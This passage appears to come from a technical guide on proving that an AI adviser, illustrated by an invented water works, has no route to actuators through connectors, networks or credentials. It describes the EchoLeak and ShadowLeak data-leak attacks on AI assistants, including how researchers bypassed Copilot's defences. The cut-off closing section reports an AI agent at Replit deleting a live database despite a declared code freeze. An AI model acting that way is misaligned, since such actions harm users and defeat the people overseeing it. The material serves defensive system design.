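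Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory in June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers, so EchoLeak is evidence only of what the design allowed.

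Copilot already had a classifier to detect malicious instructions, a filter that removed links from its answers, and a list of sites from which the display could load content. The researchers got past all three. Each defence depended on distinguishing harmful content from harmless content, which is unnecessary if the display loads nothing.

Links that a user has to click are a harder case for the graph because the path runs through a person. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same assistant, in which clicking a link in an answer sent data to an attacker. If a reviewer deletes the operators from the graph, this path disappears and the guarantee appears to hold. But a user who thinks she is opening a document doesn't know she is sending data, so she can't serve as a safeguard. An advice screen should therefore not contain clickable links either. Amazon dealt with a data leak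 in its assistant Q for Business by no longer displaying links.

### What a read-only label is worth

MCP tools can carry labels called annotations, one of which is "readOnlyHint". A supplier who sets it to true is stating that the tool does not modify its environment. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* explains this as not creating, updating or deleting data in any system. A buyer might conclude that an adviser cannot act if all its tools set this label to true.

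The client receives the label before it calls the tool, and may use it to decide whether to ask the user for confirmation. The protocol does not check the label against the tool's code. The Model Context Protocol project points out that a supplier can label a tool read-only and have it delete the user's files. In a post, the project says that these labels, called annotations, "aren't enforcement" and directs anyone who needs a guarantee to network controls or sandboxing (running a program in a confined environment). The specification requires clients to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server.

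Many tools have no annotations. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) puts the share at 26.0 per cent of 98,291 tools, and *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) puts it at 58.8 per cent of 2,766. Much of the difference comes from one large publisher that fills in its annotations from a template. Without its tools, the lower figure rises to 47.2 per cent.

The evidence is better for written descriptions, which come from the same suppliers. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. They define a tool as having undeclared side effects if its code has any effect that its description does not disclose. Their example is a weather tool that also stores the user's queries, updates the user's profile and reports each query to an analytics service.

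Of 19,200 tools, 1,907 (9.93 per cent) had a description that did not match the code, and 35 per cent of the servers offered at least one such tool. Most mismatches concerned the tool's purpose, and many descriptions overstated what the code did. About a quarter of the mismatched tools, or roughly 2.5 per cent of all the tools, had undeclared side effects.

The comparison relied on a language model, so the researchers checked 400 of its results by hand. Eight of the 200 tools it had flagged as mismatched were consistent, and five of the 200 it had passed were mismatched. If the same proportion of the roughly 15,000 tools it passed were mismatched, it overlooked several hundred, and the true share is somewhat higher than 9.93 per cent.

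A tool accurately labelled read-only can still send information to outside parties. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, the most common combination of labels, found on 39.9 per cent of tools, is read-only and "open-world", meaning that the tool may contact outside parties. A web search, for example, changes no records but sends the search company whatever the model put in the query.

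### Removing or narrowing a connector

The most reliable measure is to leave the tool out of the build, so the finished software contains no code to carry out the call. A reviewer should check the installed package as well as the source code, because the two can differ.

A fixed output format limits what the remaining connectors can carry. A separate program accepts output that matches a set pattern and discards everything else. The program has to be separate because asking the model to keep to a format is only a behavioural safeguard. At the water works, the pattern could be a single number from 0.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.1. That allows 51 values, so each recommendation carries at most log₂ 51 ≈ 5.7 bits, too little for a web address or a command. But if the adviser issued a recommendation every minute, it could send about 8,200 bits, or about one kilobyte, in a day. A program that knew how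 to decode the numbers could extract a short message.

The format also restricts the output only as much as its least restricted field does. Operators need reasons to judge a recommendation, but a free-text field for reasons can hold a web address or a command. The developers could make the model choose from a list of prepared reasons, such as "river cloudier than yesterday", or send the free text only to a display that does not interpret it as links or commands.

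Limiting a system to a short list of permitted outputs does not by itself make it advisory. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026) proposes that an explicit rule, separate from text generation, should choose from a finite set of actions. In one of the paper's tests, a calendar assistant can either ask the user a question or create the event. The rule makes this choice easier to inspect, but the assistant can still act by creating the event.

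Plain-text display removes the connector that EchoLeak depended on. It shows an image's address as text instead of fetching the image.

Designers can also let data pass between two services in only one direction. *Beyond Thresholds* (Sofat and Sodhi, 2026) describes a system for refrigerated food transport. One service estimates a shipment's remaining shelf life, its current rate of deterioration, the uncertainty of the estimate and the risk of spoilage. It passes these figures to a second service, where a language model returns an explanation, a ranked list of actions and a confidence score. Because the interface is one-way, the shelf-life estimate does not change if the model wrongly describes spoiling milk as fresh.

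This interface protects the estimate, but the model's output can still affect the shipment. The model ranks five possible actions, including rerouting the shipment and adjusting the storage temperature. Another service selects the highest-ranked action that satisfies the logistical constraints and sends it to the logistics software. No human approves the action at this point, so the system counts as acting under the execution test. It would be advisory if the ranked list went to a dispatcher's screen and there were no link to the logistics software. In the paper's simulations, the full system chose the best action in 99.5 per cent of cases, while a conventional search over the possible actions did so in 100 per cent. Connecting the language model to the logistics software therefore had no advantage over connecting a conventional program in those simulations.

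Sofat and Sodhi's published code also differs from their design. It combines the services into a "modular monolith", a single program with separate parts. Such parts normally share memory, so the one-way rule depends on how the programmers wrote them rather than on a boundary between services. A company that installed this version could not cite the design document as proof of the separation.

### Listing every reader of the output

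To verify that no connector leads to an actuator, a reviewer needs a complete list of what reads the model's output. Each way of compiling such a list has gaps, so she makes four lists independently, from the code, the configuration, the bill of materials and the observed traffic, and compares them.

The reviewer searches the code for every place where the program displays, sends or saves the output, and follows the output from there. Shi and colleagues automated a similar search. Their program finds where the code registers each tool, follows the tool's function calls to a depth of three, and extracts sensitive operations such as web requests. A reviewer has to go further, since a connector could be four calls down. She also can't rely on a clean report from a standard security scanner. Of 197 tools with confirmed mismatches, the scanner Bandit flagged 34 and Semgrep flagged five, although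 neither was designed to find such mismatches.

Configuration files can add connectors that do not appear in the code. *MCP-Eco* (2026) draws on 9,200 declarations in which software projects list the MCP servers they use and the commands that start them. The reviewer also needs the settings for shared folders, scheduled jobs and message forwarding.

A bill of materials lists the components in the finished software, including those that came with other components. It can reveal a mail library that nobody chose to include, but not whether any code uses it.

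Network traffic can reveal readers of the model's output that nobody documented, so the reviewer records every connection to and from the model's server, including those that other machines open. Her record may still miss connections from the AI provider's own computers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that OpenAI has since fixed. The request that carried the data out came from the provider's side, so it could be missing from the customer's records.

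A period with no recorded connections is also weak evidence that no unknown reader exists. If such a reader connects on any given day with probability p, independently of other days, the chance of seeing nothing for 30 days is (1 − p)³⁰, which is still above 5 per cent when p is 1 in 11. A month of recording would very likely miss a job that runs once a year.

The reviewer then puts the lists side by side, with one row for each reader. If a reader is missing from any list, she finds out why and checks the explanation on the system itself. She repeats this for each reader's output until every path ends at an operator, an actuator or a component whose output nothing reads.

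### The forgotten reader at the water works

The design of the invented water works shows only one reader of the model's output, the advice screen. The inventory produces four entries:

| Entry | Code | Configuration | Bill of materials | Traffic over 30 days | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice screen | Sends it each recommendation | Gives its address | Display library | Every minute | Intended |
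| Log file on the model's server | Saves each recommendation | Gives its folder | Logging library | None, because the file is local | Engineers use it to trace faults |
| Mail library | Never calls it | No mail server | Present | None | Came with the supplier's reporting package |
| Unknown office computer | No mention | May read the log folder | No mention | Every night at 02:00 | None at first |

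The office computer runs the purchasing department's stock program. Two years earlier, someone there got permission to read the log to forecast chlorine use. Every night the program multiplies the latest recommended dose by the expected flow of water. If the stock will not last, it emails the chlorine supplier an order for 30 days' supply. The model's developers never heard about the program, and their code contains no reference to it because the program fetches the log itself.

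Suppose the works treats 5,000 cubic metres of water a day. At 2.1 milligrams per litre, it needs 10.5 kilograms of chlorine a day, or 315 kilograms for 30 days. If a fault makes the model output 210 instead of 2.1, the pump stays at 1.6, but that night the stock program orders 31.5 tonnes of chlorine.

The model still cannot change the chlorine dose. But an order to a supplier is also an actuator, and the works had left it out of A, the set of things the model must not reach. A contained only the pump and the controller. The supplier might query such a large order, but the works cannot count on that. If the delivery arrived, the works would have the kind of large stock that Kletz wanted chemical plants to avoid.

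The works closes the shared folder and rebuilds the software without the mail library. The stock program now reads the doses from the plant controller's records, so the model can influence an order only if an operator has accepted its advice. The reviewer repeats the inventory and adds a test. She makes the adviser output 4.9, a dose it would never normally recommend, and searches the works' other systems for that number over the following weeks. She warns the operators beforehand and disconnects the pump from the controller while 4.9 is on the screen, in case somebody has written another script that copies doses to the controller.

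## Routes: one-way links and proof that no path leads back

After the repairs at the invented water works, only the advice screen and a local log file receive the chlorine adviser's output. But the adviser's server still has a network cable. An intruder who took over the server could install another connector, though it couldn't reach anything without a route.

### Operational technology and the Purdue levels

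Engineers call the programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes *operational technology* (OT). It includes plant controllers, fire controls and electronic door locks. Information technology (IT) handles a company's mail, accounts and records. The Purdue Model covers both, and the parts of the water works fit into its levels as follows:

| Level | Typical contents | At the water works |
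|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Chlorine sensor, chlorine pump |
| 1 | Local controllers | Plant controller |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Control panel |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site, with stores of past readings | Data store, chlorine adviser |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Purchasing department's stock program |

CISA and its partner agencies note in their joint guidance of December 2025 that predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant.

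The agencies encourage plants to push data out to an AI system so that the system needs no persistent access into the OT network. They also advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and because AI may respond too slowly. They add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants, since these models can fabricate plausible but false information. The guidance is voluntary and does not forbid active control.

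Read literally, the warning about language models doesn't rule out a model that only recommends a chlorine dose, because the operator makes the decision. But the reason behind the warning also applies to advice. The agencies point out that false information can lead decision-makers to create unsafe operating conditions.

### Pushing data out

The chlorine adviser needs fresh readings every minute. In a pull design, its server opens a connection into the plant and requests them. The plant's network must accept connections from that server, and a machine inside the plant must interpret whatever arrives, so an intruder on the server could send something other than a request for readings.

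In a push design, a program inside the plant opens the connection and sends the readings out. The network can then block every connection that starts on the adviser's side. The agencies also recommend "brokered" designs, in which an intermediary passes on the data. For transfers to business networks, they recommend one-way patterns and audited staging buffers, holding areas where staff can check what leaves.

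Pushing data doesn't by itself remove the return route. Most network connections use a protocol called TCP, in which the receiver acknowledges the data and the sender resends anything unacknowledged. Every push over TCP therefore brings some traffic back into the plant, so the graph G still needs an arrow from the adviser's side to the plant. A well-written sending program uses the acknowledgements and ignores anything else in the replies, but a flaw in the program might let a malicious reply do more than acknowledge data.

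### A link with no way back

A one-way gateway removes the path from the adviser back to the plant. The plant's side has a transmitter, typically a light source that feeds an optical fibre, and the adviser's side has only a light detector. There is no second fibre. Even an intruder who controls all the software on the adviser's side cannot send anything through the gateway, because that side has no transmitter.

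At the water works, a reading would pass through the gateway in four steps:

1. The data store sends the reading over an ordinary connection to a small computer on the plant's side of the gateway, which acknowledges it.
2. This computer removes the network protocol and transmits the bare data as pulses of light.
3. A second computer, on the adviser's side, turns the pulses back into data and writes them to a copy of the data store.
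4. The adviser reads the copy.

The main drawback of a one-way link is that the transmitter can't receive confirmation that a message arrived. Suppose one message in 1,000 is lost. The works sends a reading every minute, or 525,600 a year, so it would lose about 526 of them a year. If the gateway sends every message twice and the losses are independent, both copies are lost once in a million times, or about one reading every two years.

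But losses are often not independent. If somebody switches off the receiving computer for an hour, both copies of 60 readings are lost. Numbering the messages lets the receiver detect the gap, but the receiver cannot request the missing readings over a one-way link. The plant could retransmit the whole day's readings every night. The advice screen should also show the age of the latest reading, because an operator might otherwise follow a recommendation based on the state of the river several hours earlier.

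The works also has to buy and maintain a duplicate data store. The supplier's engineers cannot log in through the gateway to fix a fault in the plant, and software updates for the plant have to come in another way. The advice screen must stay on the adviser's side of the gateway, even if it hangs beside the control panel, so the operator has to read a dose from one screen and type it into another.

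Having no network connection between the advice screen and the controller is inconvenient, but it is also a safeguard. A script that copied doses from the screen to the controller could not run until an engineer laid a cable between them.

An inspector should record which side of a one-way gateway holds the transmitter, because the gateway's direction matters as much as its presence. A gateway that only lets data into a plant would keep the plant's records secret, but it would also carry a model's commands to the controller.

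### Firewalls

Networks carry data in small units called packets. A *firewall* is a device or program that checks each packet against a list of rules, then forwards or drops it. An administrator could write a rule that drops every packet from the adviser to the controller, but the cable could still carry traffic in both directions.

A firewall rule protects the system only while it is in place. An administrator can delete the rule in a minute, perhaps because a supplier needs access for an afternoon, and forget to restore it. A flaw in the firewall's software might let an intruder change the rule remotely. To reverse a one-way gateway, by contrast, somebody has to open the cabinet and fit new parts.

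A firewall is cheaper than a one-way gateway, and it permits acknowledgements, remote repairs and a single data store. Those are good reasons to choose a firewall where a wrong command would do little harm. But an inspector must recheck a firewall after every change to its rules, while a gateway mostly needs rechecking after somebody has worked on the wiring.

### One-way flow in nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a guide for such links at nuclear plants, Regulatory Guide 5.71. The NRC announced the guide's first revision in *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023) and released a draft of the second in June 2026. Plants do not have to follow the guide, because NRC regulatory guides describe acceptable methods and are not regulations.

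In its February 2022 draft of the first revision, the NRC describes an acceptable design with five concentric security levels. The levels are numbered in the opposite order from the Purdue Model's, so Level 4 is the most protected and holds the digital equipment for safety and security functions. Data may flow from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, but not back. The NRC prefers hardware that enforces this direction, such as a transmitter at the more secure level and a receiver at the less secure one. An AI adviser at Level 2 could therefore receive readings from Level 4 through two gateways but could not send output back through either.

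The same draft does, however, allow equipment at a lower level to start communications with protected equipment at a higher level if the plant justifies the exception and analyses its security risk. A plant that complies with the guide may therefore still have a return path, so an inspector has to ask for the list of exceptions.

Analogue wiring can sometimes provide a simpler one-way link. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, lists analogue interfaces among the one-way methods for separating a plant's operating equipment from its monitoring equipment. For example, a sensor might represent water temperature by the strength of an electric current. A monitoring system can read that current, but an intruder has no network connection to use because the current carries no network packets.

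The NRC says in the draft that a data diode, its term for a one-way gateway, is not adequate protection by itself. An attack can also arrive in purchased equipment, on portable media, over a wireless link or with a person who walks into the plant. The NRC counts equipment as indirectly connected if it sits behind a one-way device, or if it has no network cable but receives files by hand.

### A second channel beside the control system

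Chemical companies turned to one-way export for a commercial reason. Modern sensors and valves record a great deal about their own condition, but the companies could not easily get this data out of their control systems. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, proposed a design called NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA), in which a second communication channel would carry the data out without affecting the control system. According to *MTP and NOA* (2021), a joint report by NAMUR and the industry bodies ProcessNet, VDMA and ZVEI, the chemical company Bayer was using NOA to collect data on the condition of more than 4,000 measuring points.

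NAMUR sets out the design in numbered recommendations. The first, NE 175, describes the overall architecture and specifies read-only access to the plant's data for outside programs. NE 177 divides the system into three security zones: core process control, on-site monitoring and optimisation, and off-site monitoring and optimisation. An advisory system on a server at the plant would belong to the second zone, and one in a supplier's cloud would belong to the third.

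A security gateway is placed between the core and the monitoring zones. NAMUR's *NE 177 is newly published* (2021) lists one-way data flow with no feedback path among the gateway's basic requirements. The recommendation also defines two protection profiles, Basic and Extended, with different levels of security.

NOA documents call the outlet a "NOA diode", but a buyer cannot tell from that name whether the one-way direction depends on hardware. CPP's *Implementation of the NOA concept*, a trade-press article, describes the data diode as "symbolic". A buyer should ask what physically prevents a signal from returning, and have someone inspect the inside of the device.

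A plant that adopted only NE 175 and NE 177 could give an AI adviser all the data it needed without giving it a route back through the gateway. NE 178 adds a separate return path. *MTP and NOA* says that the second channel cannot affect the security or availability of the installed equipment under any circumstances. It also describes "equally secure paths back" that can close optimisation loops, in which a program measures the process, calculates an improvement and has the plant apply it. The claim can hold only for the export, because a return path that can change a valve setting affects the process by design, however carefully the plant checks each request.

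### A request to close a valve

NE 178 calls this return path, where requests are checked, *verification of request*. Valve World Expo, an industry trade fair, summarises the published version as a way to send recommendations for action back into the core control system "in a highly automated manner".

Pakala and Diedrich, in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, built a software prototype around a water tank. A pump fills the tank through inlet valve 0041, and outlet valve 0043 drains it. A controller reads a level sensor and switches the valves to keep the water between a minimum and a maximum level. Pakala and Diedrich worked from an article about the draft of NE 178, so the published NE 178 may differ in detail.

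In the example, an optimisation program outside the core control system wants to shut off the water supply. It has no direct access to the valve. It sends a request to one server, which passes it to a second server that can change the plant's settings. The request goes through these steps:

1. **Authentication and authorisation.** The program uses a certificate to obtain an access token, which it needs for every exchange. Its request includes an identifier, a description, a priority, an expected impact and a time.
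2. **Verification.** The first server checks that this program may make this request. The prototype allows only two requests, to close the inlet valve and to open it.
3. **Mapping.** The servers translate the request into the plant's own terms. "Close the valve that regulates the water flow into the tank" becomes a change to valve 0041, and then to the variable in the control software that operates it.
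4. **Acceptance.** The second server checks whether the plant is ready. It might refuse because staff who should be present are missing. The tank needs no staff, so it accepts.
5. **Mapping verification.** The second server reads the current water level and rejects the request if the level is below the midpoint between the minimum and the maximum.
6. **Feedback.** After execution or rejection, the second server informs the first, which informs the program. The program never communicates with the second server directly.

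Suppose the minimum is 20 centimetres and the maximum 80, so the midpoint is 50. The second server would execute the request at 62 centimetres and reject it at 45. A faulty program could not cut off the supply to a nearly empty tank, and an intruder controlling that program could request only the two permitted changes.

The prototype also has weaknesses. When the program requests that the inlet valve close, the execution step also closes the outlet valve. This may be sensible, since it keeps the remaining water in the tank, but Pakala and Diedrich do not explain it. The feedback then reports the request as "implemented" because the variables have changed, so the program would receive the same message if a valve had stuck. The checks also don't limit how often a program may send requests, so a faulty program could close and reopen the inlet valve all day while the tank was more than half full.

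### Whether such a system still only advises

According to Pakala and Diedrich, NE 178 calls for efforts to automate the acceptance step and keep people out of it. That makes sense for optimisation, where having a person approve every small adjustment would slow the process down. It also means that nobody has to authorise individual changes.

If a reviewer deletes the operators from the graph of the tank, a path still runs from the optimisation program through both servers to the valve. A language model in the program's place would be acting rather than advising, at level A3 on Liu and Liu's scale. NE 175 provides read-only access to the devices and NE 178 provides write access, according to the abstract of *Modelling of the NAMUR NE 178 “Verification of Request” concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2025), the journal version of the water-tank paper.

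A plant could put a person back into the acceptance step. If her click made the second server change the valve, the setup would be equivalent to the confirm button. To make the system advisory, the first server would have to show the request on a screen and have no link to the second. An operator who agreed with the request would close the valve from the control panel.

The checks are useful even then. A screen that shows only requests within the permitted range, with the current water level beside them, would save the operator from considering dangerous requests. NE 178's sequence of checks doesn't require a machine to carry out the result.

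A plant can also give one program access to the return path and withhold it from the adviser. The inspector then has to check whether the program with access reads the adviser's output, since that program could pass the advice on as its own request.

### Asking whether any packet can get through

A few test connections from the adviser's server would reveal a wide-open route but could miss a narrow one. In IPv4, the older and still common version of the internet protocol, firewall rules typically match packets on five fields: the sender's and receiver's addresses (32 bits each), the port numbers that identify the programs at either end (16 bits each), and the protocol (8 bits). These 104 bits allow about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. Trying them all at a billion packets a second would take about 600 trillion years.

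In *network reachability analysis*, software reads the configuration of every firewall, router and switch and builds a mathematical model of what each device does, without sending any packets. It then analyzes possible packets in large sets. For instance, a rule about one sender and one receiver covers all 2⁴⁰ combinations of ports and protocol at once.

Let P be the set of all packets that the adviser's server could send, including packets with a false sender's address. For each device d, let T_d be the function that takes the set of packets arriving at d and returns the set that d forwards. If packets pass through the devices d₁, d₂, … dₙ in turn on their way to the controller, the set that arrives is

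> T_dₙ( … T_d₂(T_d₁(P)) … ).

The software calculates this set for every possible chain of devices. If all the sets are empty, no packet from the server can reach the controller in the modelled network. If any set contains packets, the software can print an example so the engineer knows what to look for.

Suppose the water works had chosen a firewall instead of a one-way gateway. It stands between the plant network, with the controller and the control panel, and the network that holds the data store, the adviser and the advice screen. The firewall applies the first rule that matches a packet:

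| Order | Sender | Receiver | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Addresses 0 to 15 | Plant controller | Forward |
| 2 | Adviser's server (address 5) | Anything in the plant | Drop |
| 3 | Plant controller | Data store (address 20) | Forward, and let replies through |
| 4 | Anyone | Anyone | Drop |

The firewall forwards the adviser's packets to the controller because address 5 also falls under rule 1, which the firewall applies before rule 2. A contractor added rule 1 when he installed the controller, and nobody removed it. An engineer who reads only rule 2 would conclude that the adviser cannot reach the controller. The analysis shows that it can, because the set of packets that arrive isn't empty. Once the engineer deletes rule 1, the firewall drops all packets that the adviser's server sends to the controller from its own address.

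Even so, a path remains from the adviser to the controller, because the adviser sends queries to the data store and the data store replies to the controller under rule 3. No single packet travels the whole path, but an intruder on the adviser's server might take over the data store and send malicious replies from there. The analysis therefore has to cover all 30 ordered pairs of the six machines. The engineer draws an arrow from one machine to another if some packet can get from the first to the second, then searches this graph for paths, as for the graph G, and finds the route through the data store.

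This search assumes that any machine that receives a packet might pass on anything. It will therefore sometimes report a route that no intruder could use, and engineers may have to spend time showing that it is harmless. Assuming instead that every machine in between works as intended would defeat the purpose of a structural guarantee.

### An island around the model

The one-way gateway makes the search much simpler. The works keeps the original data store on the plant's side and puts three machines on a small, separate network: the receiving computer with its copy of the data, the adviser's server and the advice screen. Apart from the gateway, no cable joins this network to any other.

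Call these three machines the island, S. If no arrow leaves S except to an operator, then after deleting the operators, nothing outside S is reachable from the model:

> If M ∈ S and no arrow in G − H leaves S, then Reach(M, G − H) ⊆ S.

Any path from the model to something outside S would need an arrow leaving S, and there are none. So if S contains no actuators, no path leads from the model to an actuator. The inspector only has to examine the three machines and their exits, not trace every connection in the rest of the works.

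An island around the model also protects actuators outside the plant. If the works had instead put the gateway between the controller and the data store, with the data store on the adviser's side, the adviser could not have reached the pump through the gateway, but it could have written false doses into the data store. If the purchasing department's stock program had read those doses, the program would have ordered too much chlorine.

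### Routes that the configuration leaves out

If the analysis finds no route, this proves that none exists in the model of the network. The software builds that model from configuration files, so the model omits any connection the files don't record, and the result may be wrong as soon as somebody plugs in another cable. How far the proof supports a claim about the plant itself has to be judged in the safety case.

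Four kinds of route are easy to miss:

| Route | How it could carry the model's output | What an inspector can do |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance laptop | An engineer copies log files from the adviser's server and later connects the same laptop to the controller | Look for laptops that both sides use, and give each side its own |
| Wireless link | The adviser's server has a radio that joins the plant's wireless network | List the radios in every machine, and remove those nobody needs |
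| Vendor's remote access | A supplier's modem connects the server to an outside network | Look for modems and extra cables, and ask suppliers what their products connect to |
| Removable media | Someone uses the same memory stick on the adviser's server and in the plant | Keep separate sticks for each side |

The laptop may never be connected to the adviser's server and the controller at the same time. The engineer connects it to the server on Monday and to the controller on Thursday. A file copied to the laptop on Monday can still be there on Thursday, so the graph has an arrow for each connection. Deleting the engineer from the graph doesn't remove this path if the laptop can carry files he hasn't examined.

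Under the NRC's draft, a plant may treat such a laptop either as critical equipment or as a portable device subject to its own controls. The draft also warns that standalone equipment can lose its isolation by accident, since many ordinary devices contain communications hardware and somebody may install one without noticing that hardware.

Suppliers can also create routes. According to CISA and its partners, some OT products now contain AI that may need an internet connection to function, and suppliers may not disclose functions that make outside connections. The agencies advise owners to ask whether the product can run on the premises without continuous access to the supplier's cloud. Any new remote connection a plant approves should pass through its existing buffer network or jump host, a guarded computer that remote users must go through.

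Somebody has to inspect the equipment to find connections that the files omit. In the NRC's draft, an inspector starts at each piece of critical equipment and traces every connection into and out of it to its end. She also examines the controls along the way, including firewalls and data diodes, and resolves discrepancies, such as a cable missing from the drawings. If she can't follow a cable through a wall, an electrical test may confirm where it goes.

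Searching outwards from the equipment, following the arrows backwards, gives the same answer as searching outwards from the model. Doing both is useful because the two searches start with different people's records. The people who run the adviser may know about a cable that the plant's electricians have forgotten, or vice versa.

In the misconfigured tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the isolation was assumed but not verified. Checking the actual network beforehand could have revealed the internet access.

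### The cabinet behind the adviser

At the water works, the analysis of the configuration shows no way out of the island. But when the inspector opens the cabinet behind the adviser's server, she finds a small modem with a mobile phone connection, which the model's supplier installed to send updates. In the pump room she finds another modem, which the pump's manufacturer uses to monitor wear and can use to adjust the pump's settings.

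Neither modem appears in the works' network files. Each supplier knew only about its own modem and considered it harmless. Together, the modems could form a route from the adviser's server to an outside network, then through the pump's modem to the pump. An intruder would have to get past the manufacturer's login, so the route might be hard to use, but the works can no longer claim that no route exists.

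The works removes the modem from the adviser's server, which closes the exit from the island. Model updates now arrive on a memory stick. The NRC's draft accepts updates to equipment behind a data diode if the plant checks them for known malware and protects them from alteration in transit. The works takes both precautions. It also paints the stick red and never uses it on the plant's side, because a stick that has been in the adviser's server could carry the model's output there.

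Removing the pump's modem as well would protect the pump from intruders who have nothing to do with the adviser. The manufacturer objects that it could no longer warn the works about a worn bearing. The works offers to send the manufacturer readings through a second one-way gateway, and the manufacturer can telephone if it sees a problem.

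## Credentials: whose authority a command would carry

An intruder who reached the pump's modem at the water works would still have had to log in. Likewise, a model that can reach the pump cannot control it if it has no credential that the pump accepts and cannot use anyone else's.

A missing credential is weaker protection than a missing cable. A pump still receives commands that lack the right credential, and a flaw in its login software might let one through. But some advisory systems need a connection to the machine they must not change. A model that recommends drug doses has to look up a patient's weight and kidney function, and the server that holds those records may also accept prescriptions. Unless the hospital copies its records to a second server behind a one-way gateway, only the limits on the model's credential stop it from prescribing.

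*Authentication* establishes who sent a request, such as by checking a password or certificate. *Authorisation* determines whether that sender may perform the requested action. A dose adviser that tried to prescribe should pass authentication, under its own name, and fail authorisation. The *scope* of a credential is the set of actions and data it covers. Under the rule of *least privilege*, each person or program gets only the permissions its task requires.

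### Permission to read without permission to write

FHIR is a standard for exchanging health records, and SMART on FHIR is a permission system for apps that use it. *SMART App Launch*, a specification from HL7, the standards body behind both, assigns a letter to each of five permissions: create (c), read (r), update (u), delete (d) and search (s). An app requests sets of permissions called scopes, and the hospital's authorisation server determines which to grant. For instance, the scope "patient/Observation.rs" lets an app read and search one patient's measurements but not add or change any.

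A dose adviser might hold that scope and "patient/MedicationRequest.rs", which covers the patient's prescriptions. To prescribe, it would have to create a MedicationRequest, and the server would refuse because the scope doesn't include c, the create permission.

Version 1 of the specification had broader permissions. "Read" covered reading and searching, while "write" covered creating, updating and deleting. HL7 warns that a server could mistake "read" for a set of single-letter permissions, pick out the r and d, and grant permission to delete.

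A hospital can also grant write access by accident. One of the specification's examples has the goal "Read all available data about a patient", but its scope is "patient/\*.cruds", which also allows creating, updating and deleting. The asterisk stands for every type of record, including types that the hospital adds later. The server may also grant a different scope from the one the app requested, even a broader one, so an inspector has to check the scope the server granted. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* applies least privilege to the data as well, so an app that needs only vital signs should request only those.

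The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), known as PSD2, treats account information and payment initiation as separate services, and a company's permission to offer one does not include the other. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2015/2366*, a summary of the law, an account-information service gives customers an overview of their finances. A payment-initiation service starts a payment, at the customer's request, from an account at another provider. A budgeting app with permission only for account information can advise a customer to move 500 euros into savings, but she has to make the transfer herself.

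The legal permission limits what the company may do, but it doesn't disable any software. If the customer gave the app her banking password, the app might be able to log in and make the transfer, although the company would have no right to. A company that offers both services does have permission to act, so an inspector has to find out which credentials its advisory software holds.

### Acting under the operator's login

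Under SMART on FHIR, an app that works on a user's behalf can perform at most the actions that are both within the app's scope and permitted to the user. This limit is sensible for most apps, but it can be far too broad for an adviser because the operator has permission to act. With the scope "user/\*.cruds", which covers every action, the adviser can do whatever the operator can do through the FHIR interface.

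An AI adviser can inherit its operator's authority even if nobody grants it a scope. When a person logs in to a website, the site typically gives her browser a session token, which the browser attaches to every later request. An AI assistant that can click and type in that browser sends its requests with the same token, so the token doesn't show whether the person or the assistant made a given request.

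Suppose the water works' control panel ran in a browser, and an operator installed an assistant in that browser to explain the readings. The assistant is meant to reach the control panel only through the operator, but it can reach it directly through her browser. If a reviewer deletes the operator from the graph, her browser and its open session still connect the assistant to the pump. The works' records would also show her name beside every dose the assistant set.

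The assistant needs its own read-only account and has to run in a browser where no operator is logged in. Telling it not to press the buttons would be a behavioural safeguard.

### The confused deputy

An adviser can sometimes get a change made without any authority, if another program uses its own authority at the adviser's request. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files there. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

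The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from both the customer and the system, with no way to specify which it was using for a particular file. He argues that checking file names in the compiler would not have helped much. The directory had no name yet when the programmers wrote the code, it held other sensitive files, and some requests to write there were legitimate. Tymshare then added a command for switching between the two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

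Hardy's solution was the *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and gives its holder permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, so a customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct the output there. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and ordinary lists of permissions are fundamentally different, although they may look like two ways of recording the same facts.

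The same failure could affect an adviser. Suppose a model has no permission to write files but can have a reporting program save a chart under a name the model chooses. If the reporting program can write to the folder that holds the dose settings, the model can overwrite them. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), published by Semgrep, which sells security software, predicts that AI agents will create confused deputies in very large numbers. The prediction is plausible, since a model that uses its tools to follow an attacker's instructions is itself a confused deputy.

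### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI agent from Replit, a company that makes programming tools. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems.

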